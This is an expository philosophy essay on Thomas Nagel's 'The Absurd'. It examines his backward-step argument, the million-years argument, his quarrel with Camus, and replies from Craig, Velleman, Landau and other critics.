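# Thomas Nagel's "The Absurd" and the argument that nothing we do will matter in a million years

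## What Nagel argued in "The Absurd"

Thomas Nagel's "The Absurd" is a short essay on why people sometimes feel that human life is absurd, and whether they are right. He wrote it for a 1971 symposium on the meaning of life and reprinted it in his 1979 collection *Mortal Questions*.

Nagel opens by rejecting the popular arguments that life is absurd because nothing we do now will matter in a million years, because we are tiny and short-lived, or because we all die. He still thinks people who use these arguments have noticed something true about their lives, and he spends the rest of the essay trying to say what it is.

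### A gap that nobody can close

Nagel starts from the everyday use of "absurd", which describes a situation with an obvious gap between what someone claims or hopes for and how things really are. One of his examples is a person who gives a complicated speech in support of a motion that has already passed. The speech may be good, but the speaker treats it as if it could still affect the outcome.

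People usually try to get out of situations like this. The speaker could treat the speech as a formality, persuade the meeting to reopen the vote, or sit down. Even someone who is stuck can normally imagine a change that would remove the absurdity. Nagel says plenty of lives are absurd in this ordinary, non-philosophical way because of people's particular ambitions or circumstances.

To say that human life as such is absurd is a bigger claim. The gap would have to appear in every human life, however well it was going, and no change short of giving up life could remove it. Nagel finds such a gap within each person, between the seriousness with which we take our lives and our ability always to see everything we are serious about as "arbitrary, or open to doubt". He defines the absurd as our carrying on with almost undiminished seriousness despite doubts that we know we cannot settle. To defend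 this definition, he has to show that we can escape neither the seriousness nor the doubt.

Nagel argues that we all take our lives seriously, because nobody can live a human life without spending energy and attention on it, and spending them on one thing rather than another already treats some things as more important than others. People plan, calculate and weigh consequences. They decide whom to marry and what profession to follow, and they worry about their health, their appearance and how well they do their jobs. Some wonder for a while why they go on being salesmen or academics, then go back to work. Seriousness in this sense doesn't require solemnity, so a person who lives for pleasure or luxury, or who wants only to survive, also takes life seriously. So do people devoted to others, since their devotion only adds more lives to be serious about.

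This is hard to deny, but Nagel never says very precisely what the inflated "pretension" is, as Reitsma (2014) observes in *The Peculiar Flavor of Nagel's Metaethics*. Reitsma suggests that it is the belief that our lives and their central pursuits are truly important. But someone can put a great deal of energy into a garden without believing this. Nagel needs a kind of seriousness that involves a strong enough claim to conflict with the doubt, yet is so basic that no one can live without it. It is fair to ask whether one attitude can meet both conditions.

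### The backward step

The other half of the collision comes from self-consciousness. Human beings can view their own lives with the detached amazement of someone watching an ant struggle up a heap of sand. Nagel calls this the backward step, and he describes the most detached view it leads to as *sub specie aeternitatis*, "under the aspect of eternity".

Nagel argues that chains of reasons regularly end within ordinary life. A person with a headache needs no further purpose for taking an aspirin to be reasonable. Nagel therefore rejects the complaint that if we study to get a job and work to earn money, we still need a reason for it all. The backward step is different from this demand for one more reason, though the two are easily confused.

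When we step back, we look at the whole practice of giving reasons, including the places where it stops. We notice that it rests on responses and habits that we never question and could not defend without circularity. In the aspirin example, the headache is a good reason to take the aspirin. But if we ask why we should care about our own comfort at all, we are likely to say that pain is bad, or that we want to get on with the day, and those answers rely on the concerns we were asking about. Nagel uses the fact that justifications end against the popular arguments, and his own doubt is about the concerns where they end.

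Nagel argues that our lives are absurd because we keep caring about our aims even after we step back and see them as accidents of how we are made. The person who takes this detached view is the same person who has the concerns. If the view made us lose interest in our lives, there would be no conflict between the two, and so no absurdity.

### Larger purposes, and the quarrel with Camus

If a private career looks arbitrary from outside, one natural response is to take up something larger that might not, such as the revolution, the advance of science, or the glory of God. Nagel replies that a role in something larger need not give our lives meaning. Suppose we learned that other creatures were raising us for food, and had even developed the human race for that purpose. That role would not give our lives meaning, for two reasons. We would still not know whether the creatures' own lives had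 any significance. And although our role as food might make our lives meaningful to them, it is not clear how it could make our lives meaningful to us.

Nagel admits that religious service is different. Believers expect to share in the glory of God in a way that chickens do not share in the glory of coq au vin, and people can identify with a state or a movement so closely that its success feels like their own. He does not object to finding fulfilment this way, but he argues that anyone who can step back from their own life and doubt its point can also step back from human history, science or the kingdom of God and doubt the point of those too. Both large and small purposes satisfy us because we stop asking for reasons when we reach them. In his view, a large purpose is as good a place to stop as any other, but it does not protect us from doubt.

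For the same reason, Nagel disagrees with Albert Camus, the French writer most closely associated with the absurd. In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Camus (1942) also treats absurdity as a mismatch between two things. He says that a man who attacks a group of machine guns with a sword is absurd because of the disproportion between what the man intends and what he will meet. For life as a whole, the mismatch is between "the human need and the unreasonable silence of the world". We want reasons and unity, and the world does not supply them.

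Nagel objects that on this account a different world might have met our demands. He thinks no conceivable world containing us could do so, because we could step back from any such world and raise doubts about it that we could not settle. He therefore locates the collision "within ourselves" rather than between our demands and the world.

Nagel seems to read Camus correctly on the main point, though a reader who knew only Nagel's few sentences on Camus would underrate how much of the absurd Camus had already placed in the human mind. Camus writes that if man realised that the universe could love and suffer as he does, "he would be reconciled". Nagel denies this, because the inhabitants of a loving universe could still ask why its love should settle anything, and they would have no better answer than we have. But Camus comes close to Nagel's view in some passages. In the same chapter he says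 that the absurd lies in neither of the two things compared, and that it "depends as much on man as on the world".

### Doubt without standards

Nagel then raises an objection to his own view, about which standards we use to judge our lives when we take the backward step. If we keep our usual standards, we can judge whether our lives are worthwhile as we usually do. If we drop them, the word "matters" no longer means anything to us, and neither does the thought that nothing matters. Either way, the backward step seems to give us no new grounds for criticizing our lives.

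Nagel replies that we never drop our standards. We observe ourselves using them and see that, if challenged, we could defend them only by appealing to those same standards. If we were made differently, we would have found different things important. Nagel accepts that this differs from ordinary absurdity, where we compare a situation with some better standard that it fails to meet. In the philosophical case, we compare our seriousness with a wider context in which we can find no standards at all. He regards this as a natural extension of the ordinary idea.

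This reply limits what Nagel can conclude. The detached view could show that our lives are unimportant only if it contained a standard of importance, and he has just said that it contains none. Reitsma finds that Nagel wavers between two claims. At times Nagel seems to assume that nothing we do is truly important from the most objective vantage point, and at other times he says only that this vantage point raises doubts nobody can answer. His reply fits the second, weaker claim much better.

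The weaker claim also suits the comparison Nagel relies on most, with scepticism about knowledge. His example is the belief that he is looking at a piece of paper. That belief is false if he is dreaming, and he has no adequate grounds for ruling that out, because any evidence he could produce would consist of the same appearances that the dream hypothesis puts in doubt. Yet he claims to know that the paper is there. His knowledge, like everyone else's, depends on not feeling any need to exclude such possibilities, most of which we cannot even conceive.

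Nagel compares the person who steps back from life to a sceptic about knowledge. The sceptic notices how much he takes for granted, without discovering another reality behind the appearances. Similarly, the person who steps back finds no truer set of values, but sees that every decision rests on assumptions whose alternatives he has never ruled out. Both begin with sensible questions and continue until they run out of answers. Everyone takes aspirin anyway, and walks across the floor without first proving that it is there, but this cannot settle the doubt, because that unsupported confidence is what raised it.

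The value of the comparison depends on what one thinks of scepticism. Pritchard, in *Epistemic Vertigo and Existential Angst*, also connects doubt about knowledge with distress about the meaning of life, but he starts from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, which is far less friendly to the sceptic. On Pritchard's reading, giving reasons always presupposes a basic certainty that has no reasons behind it, so the demand that we justify all our beliefs at once is incoherent. He thinks a kind of vertigo can still remain, because it is disquieting to recognise that nothing outside our practices supports them. If the same is true of our values, Nagel's unanswerable doubts may not be real questions. We would still feel the unease, but it is less clear that our lives would be absurd, since a person who goes on living seriously would not be ignoring any genuine doubt.

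Nagel does not expect scepticism to change what anyone believes. He says we return to our ordinary convictions but regard them differently, like someone who leaves a spouse for another person and then comes back. He thinks something more basic than reason keeps us going. If people tried to live by reason alone, their beliefs and lives would collapse, and if they lost the habit of taking the world for granted, they could not recover it by reasoning. He also uses the backward step to explain why the popular arguments appeal to people who ought to see their flaws. Talk of our small size and short lives, he says, is a metaphor for looking at ourselves from outside.

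### The mouse, the escapes and the case for irony

Nagel uses the example of a mouse to show what absurdity requires. Unlike the moon in its orbit, a mouse has strivings, because it has to work to stay alive. Its life is still not absurd, because it cannot see that it is only a mouse. If it became self-aware, that change alone would make its life absurd. It would still be a mouse with a mouse's strivings, and it would return to the same frantic life, with doubts it could not answer and purposes it could not give up. Camus similarly says that if he were a cat among animals, the problem of life's meaning would not arise. His reason is that the cat belongs to the world, whereas Nagel's mouse lacks only a point of view on itself.

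We might hope to escape absurdity by removing one of its two ingredients, the detached view or our individual concerns. Nobody can avoid the detached view on purpose, because refusing it requires being aware of it. People may never reach it, or may forget it, but not by an act of will. The alternative is to give up our individual concerns and identify with the universal standpoint, an ideal that Nagel attributes to certain Eastern religions. Success would make a life less absurd, but anyone who needs willpower and years of self-denial to achieve it must take himself very seriously. Someone who simply drifted on impulse might lead a less absurd life, though he would be considerably detached from it. Nagel does not think that such a life would be meaningful either.

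The remaining response to absurdity is suicide, the question Camus began his book with. Nagel thinks we should first ask whether absurdity is a problem that needs a solution. Reitsma adds that a person who died to escape absurdity would still be taking seriously the wish not to live an absurd life.

Camus also rejects suicide, because he regards it as a form of acceptance that settles the absurd by eliminating the person aware of it. He recommends revolt, a constant refusal to be reconciled, with no expectation of success. He claims that this revolt gives life its value and restores its majesty. His hero is Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a stone uphill forever, and Camus admires him partly for "his scorn of the gods".

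Nagel calls Camus's defiance "romantic and slightly self-pitying". Their different diagnoses of the absurd partly explain the disagreement. Defiance makes some sense if the world fails to meet a reasonable demand, but if the conflict is within us, as Nagel holds, there is nobody to defy. He adds that we can be absurd only because we can see our own limits, an ability he counts among the most interesting things about human beings. He sees no reason to resent a condition that comes from perceiving our situation accurately.

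Nagel's final argument applies the detached view to absurdity itself. If we can find no reason, *sub specie aeternitatis*, to think anything important, then "that doesn't matter either", and irony is a better response than heroism or despair. This has some force against despair, because it removes one reason for distress, but it gives no positive reason for irony. If nothing matters from that standpoint, then whether we are ironic or heroic doesn't matter from there either. The positive case for irony has to come from his remarks about insight, which express a preference for one human attitude over another, based on ordinary standards within life.

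Nagel also expects little of irony. Reitsma takes him to mean that reflecting on absurdity should leave our daily strivings much as they were and change only our attitude towards them. Nagel says outright that irony does not let us escape absurdity. It would be useless to mutter "life is meaningless" while doing everything we do, because by continuing to work and strive we would show that we still took our lives seriously.

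## Does it count against our lives that nothing will matter in a million years?

The million-years argument draws a conclusion about our lives now from a claim about the distant future. People usually say only that nothing we do will matter in a million years, and leave the listener to infer that life is absurd. As John Danaher points out in *Revisiting Nagel on the Absurdity of Life (Part One)* (2013), this leaves out the principle that connects the two claims. He fills it in roughly as follows:

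1. Our lives have meaning only if what we do now will matter in a million years.
2. Nothing we do now will matter in a million years.
3. Therefore our lives are absurd.

"Absurd" here means lacking meaning, which is not Nagel's sense of the word. The exact number of years is not important. Frugé's *Permanent Value* discusses a version by the philosopher Meghan Sullivan in which an activity has meaning only if it makes "a permanent difference in the world". Most people who worry about the argument probably have this stronger condition in mind, since they would hardly feel better if our achievements lasted two million years and then vanished.

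### The case for the argument

William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher, defends the argument at length in bethinking's *The Absurdity of Life Without God*. He expects people to object that a life can be important because it influenced others or changed the course of history. He replies that this gives the life only relative significance, because influencing events cannot give it ultimate meaning if the events themselves are meaningless. Eventually, he says, the stars will burn out, matter will collapse into dead stars and black holes, and nothing will be left alive. The doctor who relieved pain and the diplomat who secured peace will have made no difference to that outcome, so Craig concludes that their lives have no ultimate significance.

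Craig thinks an ultimately meaningful life requires both God and immortality. He says he uses this claim to motivate people to search for God, and he does not offer it as evidence that God exists. We can therefore assess what he says about time without settling whether God exists.

The novelist Leo Tolstoy reached a similar view at about fifty. He had fame, land, a devoted wife and a large family, but his life still seemed meaningless to him because he and his family would die and people would forget everything he had done. Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The Meaning of Life, Equality and Eternity*, use his case to show how tempting the argument is, although they reject its conclusion. They take him to believe that a life has meaning only if it goes on forever or produces something of eternal value.

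They reply that something can be valuable without lasting forever, just as it can be valuable without being infinitely large. Perhaps only something endless could have infinite value, but they think meaning comes in degrees, so a life that produces a finite amount of good has some meaning. Waghorn (2024) disagrees in *Death Prevents Our Lives from Being Meaningful*. He says that in many contexts the only reason to deny the claim in his title is the "imperfection thesis", which holds that a life can be meaningful without involving the greatest conceivable value. But we accept the same thing about most other goods. A friendship can be good without being the best conceivable, and it is not obvious why meaning should be different.

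### What "will matter" means

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what "matter" means, even though the premise sounds obviously true. On one reading, our actions will matter in a million years if they still have effects then. Danaher suspects that premise 2 is false on this reading, because everything we do may have some effect on the future, however slight. A defender would then have to say that the effects must be large, or of the right kind. Craig requires that our actions make a difference to how the universe ends up.

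To say our actions will matter in a million years could also mean that someone will care about them then. This is closer to Tolstoy's complaint that the world would forget him. An action can have lasting effects without anyone caring about it. For example, a farmer who cleared a field thousands of years ago may have changed the landscape, even though no one remembers it.

Nagel adds "mattering, period", which is mattering without relation to any particular time. If a child's pain today matters in this sense, it will still be true in a million years that it mattered, even if the pain has left no trace and nobody knows about it.

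### "By the same token"

Nagel's best-known reply is that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then "by the same token" no fact about that time matters now. That includes the fact that our actions won't matter then.

Nagel argues only that if his opponent is right that a gap of a million years stops our lives from mattering then, the same gap stops what happens then from mattering now. He does not claim that the far future is unimportant. Someone who thinks it matters a great deal now whether anyone will be alive in a million years can accept Nagel's conditional. They should conclude that distance in time does not stop things from mattering, which leaves them with one less reason to believe premise 2.

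This weakens one of Danaher's objections. He suspects that the reply begs the question, because whether the far future matters to us now is part of the dispute. But Nagel takes premise 2 from his opponent and tries to derive from it that the far future doesn't matter to us now. Danaher's better objection is that the derivation fails, and whether he is right depends on which reading we use.

If "matter" means having effects, the symmetry reply fails. In Reasonable Faith's *Is Life Absurd without God?* (2010), Craig replies directly to Nagel that causes run from past to future. To find out whether an event makes a difference, we look at what comes after it. Events in a million years will have no effect on us, but we can't infer anything about their importance from that. Our influence on them fades, whereas they could never have influenced us, so the two claims do not hold "by the same token".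 I can also care about things that will never affect me, such as what happens to my children after my death.

If "matter" means that someone cares, I think the reply succeeds as a challenge to the authority of people in the far future. If our indifference to people in a million years would not make their lives meaningless, why should their indifference make ours meaningless? Coming later doesn't make them better judges of our lives. I think this holds even though the symmetry looks doubtful at first, since people now can care about the distant future. Danaher constantly makes decisions based on what his future might be like, and he sees no reason why the state of the universe in a million years couldn't affect how he lives. Anyone upset by the argument evidently does care about that state.

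The reply has no work to do if "matter" means mattering, period, because this kind of mattering does not depend on the date.

J. David Velleman, in *Life Absurd?*, objects to Nagel's last step. He grants that facts about the remote future don't matter now, but argues that whether our actions last is a fact about the present as well as the future. Velleman would be thrilled to learn that people would still be reading his essay in a million years. He would be thrilled by how long his words lasted, which would be "a million-year-long fact, beginning now", rather than by the future readers in themselves.

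Velleman seems right about this, so Nagel cannot dismiss our lack of permanence merely by dismissing the far future. But Velleman's point helps the million-years argument less than one might expect. He adds that he would be foolish to feel disappointed about not being read in a million years, because the hope itself would be ridiculous. Lasting that long could be a welcome extra without its absence counting against anything we do.

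### Would mattering later help?

If mattering now isn't enough to keep our present concerns from being absurd, Nagel also asks, "how would it help if they mattered a million years from now?" If memorising a shop's stock list is pointless, it would be pointless even if people still remembered the feat in a million years.

Danaher sympathises with this reply but says it shows only that lasting importance is not sufficient for meaning. It could still be necessary, as oxygen is necessary for a fire but cannot start one alone. Craig makes the same distinction using a science-fiction story about an astronaut stranded on a barren rock in space with a vial of poison and a potion for immortality. The astronaut means to drink the poison but drinks the potion by mistake, and faces a meaningless life that will never end. Craig therefore agrees with Nagel that duration alone does not make a life meaningful.

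This is a good logical point, so Nagel's question does not refute premise 1, but it gives us no reason to believe it either. Hauskeller (2017) describes conflicting intuitions. It seems preposterous that something so far off could affect the meaning of our present lives, yet we may wonder why we should bother if nothing we do makes any difference in the long run. Joshua Seachris calls the second thought the "staying-power intuition". His definition includes a "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) clause, so it falls well short of requiring permanence.

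A better reason is that later events can affect the value of earlier ones. Frugé describes a poor student who endures years of hardship to get through medical school. A successful career afterwards seems to redeem those years, while breaking down and failing seems to make them worse. Seachris (2010), in *Death, futility, and the proleptic power of narrative ending*, connects the feeling that life is futile with the power of endings in stories, including the scientific story of the universe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* therefore suggests that Nagel may be mistaken to treat the end as irrelevant, although many philosophers think such arguments arbitrarily favour the future over the past.

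The student's failure counts against the earlier years because the student endured them in order to become a doctor. The encyclopedia gives a smaller example, in which a parent spends half a day building a snow fort. If the children destroy it in five minutes, the work will seem futile. If the fort survives for a few days of games, the work won't seem futile, because the fort has lasted long enough to serve its purpose. Very little of what we do needs to last a million years to serve its purpose. For example, a doctor who treats a sick child succeeds when the child recovers.

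Love is a harder case, because it has no purpose that, once achieved, would leave us content for it to end. Some people think it would be tragic for love and happiness ever to end, even after an immense time. They may be right. But the loss would be tragic only if love had mattered while it lasted, so the loss cannot show that love never mattered.

### Begging the question

Nagel's remaining reply is that we cannot know premise 2 is true without already knowing what the argument is supposed to prove. He says that whether something will matter in a million years could make the crucial difference only if that depended on whether it matters at all. But in that case, we cannot know that someone's happiness or misery today will not matter in a million years unless we already know that it doesn't matter at all.

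This charge succeeds if "matter" means mattering, period, but not if it means having effects or being cared about. We could learn from physics that our actions will have no effects in the far future, or learn that nobody will be left to care about them, without assuming anything about whether they matter now. But the two premises are plausible on different readings. Premise 1 is close to obvious if it means that a life has no meaning when nothing in it matters, period. Premise 2 is easiest to believe if it is about effects or caring. The argument needs "matter" to mean the same thing in both premises, and whichever meaning we choose, at least one premise needs further defence.

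In Reasonable Faith's second *Is Life Absurd without God?* (2012), a reader quotes Stephen Maitzen, who argues that a performance of *Tosca* or *King Lear* does not lack significance just because it lasts a few hours. Craig replies that he never said temporary things have no significance. If God and immortality are real, he thinks, even a concert can be ultimately significant. He also denies that things lose their value over time. He thinks that if everything is going to end, they "never were ultimately significant to begin with", and time only helps us see this.

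On this view, the end of the universe does not take away any significance our lives once had, so Craig needs another reason to think they never had any. In his 2010 answer, he says that because everything will end in the same cold and lifeless state, it is ultimately insignificant who won the Second World War. He warns the reader not to reply that it mattered because good triumphed over evil, since that would assume that objective moral values can exist without God. But if there are such values, it is hard to see why the defeat of the Third Reich should stop mattering when the universe becomes lifeless. If there are none, an everlasting universe would not make it matter. The disagreement is then about whether value needs God, and how long the universe lasts is irrelevant to it.

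Frugé raises a different worry about time, which Nagel's replies don't address. Someone might agree that our lives matter while we live them, but think they will have no value for us once we are dead. Frugé rejects this too. He points out that even after someone has died, we still think it a tragedy for them that their life went badly, and he tentatively suggests that people go on existing after death as abstract objects. Even if he is wrong, the worry doesn't support the million-years argument, because anyone who has it accepts that our lives matter now.

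### Size, brevity and death

Nagel quickly rejects the claims that life is absurd because we are tiny or short-lived. If our lives are absurd at our present size, he asks, why would they be less absurd if we filled the universe? And if a life of seventy years is absurd, wouldn't an eternal one be infinitely absurd?

Danaher thinks Nagel is right about physical size. He imagines a universe that is just a box, which one person's body almost fills, so all the person can do is sit there and hope the box collapses. But he thinks Nagel is uncharitable to people who call us specks of dust, because they may be worried about how little influence we have, which is a more serious concern.

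Nagel's reply about the shortness of life has a similar weakness. He imagines the same life going on for longer, but Danaher points out that knowing we would live forever might change what our lives were like. Danaher and Craig also think immortality could be necessary for meaning but not sufficient. Nagel's reply does not rule this out, though they would still need to explain why a good life of seventy years is not enough.

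According to the argument from death, our reasons for studying, working and supporting a family lead nowhere because we die in the end. Nagel replies that taking aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from touching a hot stove needs no further purpose. He adds that if every reason needed another reason outside it, even an infinite series of reasons could not meet the demand.

Craig answers that for him the series of reasons ends in God. This avoids the regress, but Craig then accepts that the series can properly stop at some reason, so he has to explain why it can't stop at saving a child from a burn. In *On God and Our Ultimate Purpose*, Maitzen develops an idea of Nagel's and argues that we can ask what is so great about glorifying God, just as we can about any other purpose. Craig replies that God is the highest good, so nobody who understood this would still need to ask. He may be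 right, but someone who sees a child in pain doesn't usually need to ask what is so great about relieving it either.

### Why the arguments still appeal

Nagel thinks talk of size and time is a metaphor for the backward step, a way of pretending to take "a nebula's-eye view" of ourselves. If he is right, a million years is just a convenient distance from which to imagine not caring about our careers and quarrels. The feeling that follows is real, but it does not come from any fact about the future.

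Persson and Savulescu explain the argument's appeal differently. Winning a large sum of money looks important compared with events in our neighbourhood over the next few years. Compared with events across galaxies and billions of years, it looks so small that we may find it hard to care, and we wrongly conclude that it has no value. An article in *Scientific American* calls this sort of mistake "Alvy's Error" and says that we should judge our actions on a human timescale. That alone doesn't answer Craig, who denies that the human timescale is the right one. Persson and Savulescu allow that the cosmic view has some claim to be truer, since it can include everything in the narrower view, but they argue that a wider comparison makes a good thing look smaller without reducing its value.

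On their account the vast scale itself produces the feeling, whereas Nagel treats it as only an aid, and his example of watching an ant struggle up a heap of sand needs no great distance. Both explanations are plausible, but neither fits everyone who finds the argument moving. Craig remembers the fear and "unbearable sadness" he felt as a child when his father first told him that he would die. He agrees with Jean-Paul Sartre that death becomes threatening only when we think of it as our own, not when we view it from outside as if it were someone else's. Thinking of death as our own is almost the opposite of taking Nagel's backward step. For Craig, and perhaps for Tolstoy, talk of the distant future seems to express an ordinary wish from within life that they and the people they love should not come to an end.

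## Does the detached view make life absurd?

Someone can reject every argument about time, size and death and still face Nagel's own argument, which uses none of them as premises. Danaher (2013), in *Revisiting Thomas Nagel on the Absurdity of Life*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. Our lives are absurd if there is a lasting and inescapable gap between what we aspire to and what we can achieve.
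2. If we take our lives seriously while they remain unavoidably open to doubt, there is such a gap.
3. We take our lives seriously.
4. Our plans and goals are always open to doubt.
5. Therefore our lives are absurd.

Danaher focuses on steps 3 and 4 and treats step 2 as more or less a stipulation by Nagel. But the main disagreement is about step 2. Doubt about a goal makes it absurd to pursue the goal seriously only if being serious involves some claim that the doubt can undermine. A chess player who concentrates hard isn't embarrassed to learn that the rules could have been different, because concentrating doesn't require believing otherwise. For Nagel's argument to work, our seriousness about careers, children and comfort must involve such a claim, unlike the chess player's. His critics reply either that it doesn't or that the claim still holds when we view our lives from outside.

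### Where reasons stop

Danaher finds Nagel's position odd. Nagel argues that reasons can properly end within life, but then seems to find life absurd because they end there. If taking an aspirin needs no further justification, it is unclear why the lack of one should make life absurd.

Danaher acknowledges that taking the backward step is different from asking for one more reason, but he still sees a regress, since every larger purpose we appeal to is open to the same doubt.

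Velleman sets Nagel's two claims side by side and defends him, saying that "the contradiction is ours" and that this is Nagel's point. We wonder why we should bother about our own comfort, and then we take an aspirin anyway. To show this, Velleman changes Nagel's example of someone giving a speech for a motion that has already passed. He says that a speaker who doesn't know it has passed is merely ridiculous, whereas one who realises it and keeps going is absurd.

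This shows that Nagel doesn't contradict himself, but it doesn't yet show that our lives are absurd, because one of our two attitudes might be confused. If it is a mistake to ask why we should care about comfort at all, we can stop asking and go on taking aspirin for headaches.

Danaher himself rejects step 4. Some activities and states of affairs may be good in themselves, and necessarily so, in which case they aren't open to the kind of doubt Nagel needs. He expects Nagel to reply that we can question these too, as we can question everything in philosophy. But we can ask why agony is bad without doubting that it is. Nagel could say that we can't defend our certainty without arguing in a circle. That is also true of the basic rules of logic, which we would have to use to state the doubt.

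### Arbitrary, or only specific?

Velleman defends Nagel's consistency but doesn't accept his conclusion. He notices that Nagel calls our pursuits both arbitrary and open to doubt, as if these were the same thing. A choice is open to doubt if there is a right answer and we can't show that ours is right. But if someone asks us to pick a number from one to ten, our choice is arbitrary without being open to doubt, because there is no right answer.

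Velleman then argues that if arbitrariness enters human life anywhere, it must be in our constitution as human beings. Our particular choices aren't arbitrary, since Nagel himself describes people weighing consequences and worrying over details. Nor do we arbitrarily choose where to stop asking for reasons, because our constitution makes us content to stop where we do. But if justification has to end somewhere, and we are satisfied with where it ends, it is hard to see what demand we have failed to meet.

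Velleman suspects that by "arbitrary" Nagel means "highly specific", a phrase Nagel uses alongside it. From outside, human life looks like the ritual of an alien religion, full of details that seem strange to anyone who didn't grow up with them.

Looking strange to outsiders conflicts with being serious only if being serious includes wanting not to be strange. Velleman thinks that absolutists about value do want this. They hope to value things as any creature ought to value them, which would make theirs the one correct way to live. Absolutists who believe they can do this see no conflict in their lives. Only someone who doubted it was possible but couldn't give up the ambition would be in the position Nagel describes. Velleman doesn't have this ambition, and is content to be human, and to be David Velleman in particular, however peculiar he may look to outsiders.

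This seems right about much of life. A family can love its odd New Year dinner while knowing that other families eat something else. It is less convincing about morality. Someone who pulls a child away from a hot stove usually thinks that the child's pain is simply bad, not just bad by the standards of creatures like us.

Velleman replies that moral seriousness requires only a belief that our morality can make progress, by getting better at whatever moralities do for communities. He doesn't claim that this function is itself valuable, since that value would have to hold beyond any one community. But people who campaigned against slavery presumably thought they were doing more than helping their morality serve its function. If ordinary moral seriousness includes that belief, the detached view has something to undermine.

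Nagel's doubts don't depend on wanting to speak for every possible creature either. In *Living with absurdity*, Preston-Roedder (2022) partly defends Nagel with two examples that involve only human beings. Smith grew up in a socialist community and has organised much of her life around economic equality. She meets Jones, who grew up among political moderates and accepts inequalities that she thinks are deeply unjust. Jones is as intelligent, careful and well informed as Smith, and neither can persuade the other. Smith realises that she would have shared his view if she had grown up in his community. In the other example, Gray realises that his community's prejudices must have distorted some of his convictions about matters such as criminal justice or work and family, but he can't tell which ones. Smith and Gray are both distressed for a while and then return to their old convictions.

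A relativist could tell Smith that her convictions are true if she would still hold them after her best possible reflection. Preston-Roedder, who cites Velleman for a view of this kind, replies that Smith would need moral arguments to decide what good reflection is, and that those arguments would rely on judgements with equally accidental origins. The proposal doesn't help Gray, because he already believes that prejudice has shaped his convictions.

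These examples are stronger than Nagel's case of the aspirin because Smith and Gray have particular evidence that they may be wrong. They also support a narrower conclusion, that many of our convictions are less secure than we usually assume. Smith has met a sensible person who disagrees with her about equality, but few of us have met one who sees nothing bad about agony. Preston-Roedder thinks almost nobody can escape this insecurity, and he recommends a kind of faith in our deepest values instead of the irony Nagel recommends.

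### Is doubt enough?

Smith may be wrong about justice, but she may also be right. Duncan Pritchard makes a similar point about Nagel's argument as a whole in "Absurdity, Angst, and the Meaning of Life" (2010). He thinks the argument shows only that we cannot know that our lives are meaningful, not that they are absurd. It leaves us, in words that Preston-Roedder quotes, with "angst regarding whether our lives are meaningful".

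Velleman's speaker knows that the motion has passed, so the speech can't achieve anything. Someone who writes letters to a friend at sea doesn't know whether the letters will arrive, but writing them isn't absurd. Nagel's comparison with scepticism puts us in the letter-writer's position, since by his own account we don't discover from the detached view that nothing matters.

Nagel's best reply is that he never equated absurdity with meaninglessness. Unsettled doubts are enough for absurdity in his sense, and Pritchard's weaker thesis doesn't settle them. A sensible letter-writer would also allow for the chance that the letters are lost, whereas we make no such allowance when we choose a career or raise a child. The reply is fair, but it makes absurdity a milder condition than the word suggests. By the same test, it would be absurd to walk confidently across the floor, because we can't rule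 out that we are dreaming. Nagel could accept this and treat the absurdity of life as one more case of our being surer of things than we can justify.

### One life and two standards

In *Standards, Perspectives, and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Iddo Landau (2013) questions whether the detached view counts against our lives at all. He separates the perspective from which we look at a life from the standard by which we judge it. In an example he credits to Skott Brill, someone improves the lives of three people for ten years, perhaps by relieving their hunger or pain.

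Suppose someone relieves three people's hunger for ten years. Across the whole of space and time, they affect almost nothing. We will judge their life meaningless if we think that only effects on every galaxy, lasting forever, can make a life meaningful, but highly meaningful if we think that relieving this hunger is quite enough. The life and the cosmic background are the same in both cases, so the different verdicts must come from the standards. A harsh standard can also make a life seem meaningless in a much smaller setting. Landau mentions a composer who considers her life meaningless because she is not as good as Mozart.

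Joshua Seachris objects that taking the widest view also means applying a standard of what is important. People who say that a bad grade doesn't matter "in the grand scheme of things" often mean that it doesn't matter given what is really important. He adds that anyone who believes in objective value can't think that a person matters "without mattering deep down". Landau replies that this confuses how much meaning a life has with how real the meaning is. A pale red can exist as objectively as a deep red, and likewise a life can have modest meaning that is objectively sufficient.

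Hanson (2020), in *Perspectives on and Standards of Life's Meaningfulness*, argues that Landau has misunderstood the pessimists. Hanson reads them as doubting that any standard of meaning is available from the detached view, not as complaining that we affect too little of the universe for too short a time. Hanson also says that Landau hasn't explained how we should decide where to set the standard. Landau allows that someone's beliefs about God or ultimate reality can influence where they set it, so Hanson suggests that the character of the detached view might settle the question after all.

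Hanson's first point fits Nagel well, since Nagel said in 1971 that we can find no standards in the wider context. Landau rejects that claim in his answer, *Can Lives Be Seen as Meaningful Within the Cosmic Context?* (2023), and gives further reasons for preferring some standards to others. He also distinguishes Nagel's argument from those of Camus, Nicholas Rescher and Simon Blackburn, and describes his remaining difference with Hanson as more about terminology than substance.

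Part of the trouble is that calling a standard "available" can mean that we can use it or that we can defend it. On Nagel's view, we can still use our ordinary standards when we step back, as Landau says, but we can't defend them without circularity. We can't defend the demand for cosmic effects without circularity either, so someone who gives up ordinary standards for lack of support has no better reason to adopt that demand. Landau therefore seems right that looking at the whole universe gives us no reason to think less of the person who helped three others. Nagel can still doubt our ordinary standards, but his doubt applies equally to the judgement that such a life is too small to matter.

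### Nagel's later answers

Nagel returned to these questions several times. Velleman quotes a 1983 essay, "The Objective Self", in which Nagel wonders how he can be anything as specific as a particular person. Nagel admits that this sounds like "metaphysical megalomania", as though he had to think of himself as the soul of the world in disguise. The passage supports Velleman's suspicion that Nagel's trouble comes from wanting to be something more than one kind of creature among others.

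In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), as Landau describes it, Nagel contrasts an engaged, internal view, from which our lives seem necessary, with a detached, external view, from which they seem accidental. Our lives have less meaning from the external view, but still some, and Nagel thinks we can't ignore either view. Landau points out that these features needn't go together, since a person can be struck from the inside by how easily they might never have existed. This version also seems more vulnerable to Landau's main objection than the 1971 essay, because measuring a life as less meaningful from outside requires a standard.

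The dissertation *Nagel on Absurdity* argues that Nagel keeps changing what he means by the "pretension" and the "reality" that are supposed to clash. It distinguishes four doctrines of absurdity in his writings and concludes that none of them shows that human existence is absurd.

The change is clearest in "Secular Philosophy and the Religious Temperament", which appeared in French as *La philosophie séculière et le tempérament religieux* (2018). Nagel uses "religious temperament" to mean a desire for a view of the world that could do for a person's inner life what religion does for believers. People with this temperament want to "live in harmony with the universe, and not just in it", and may want this even if they think no religion is true. Nagel asks what philosophy can offer them.

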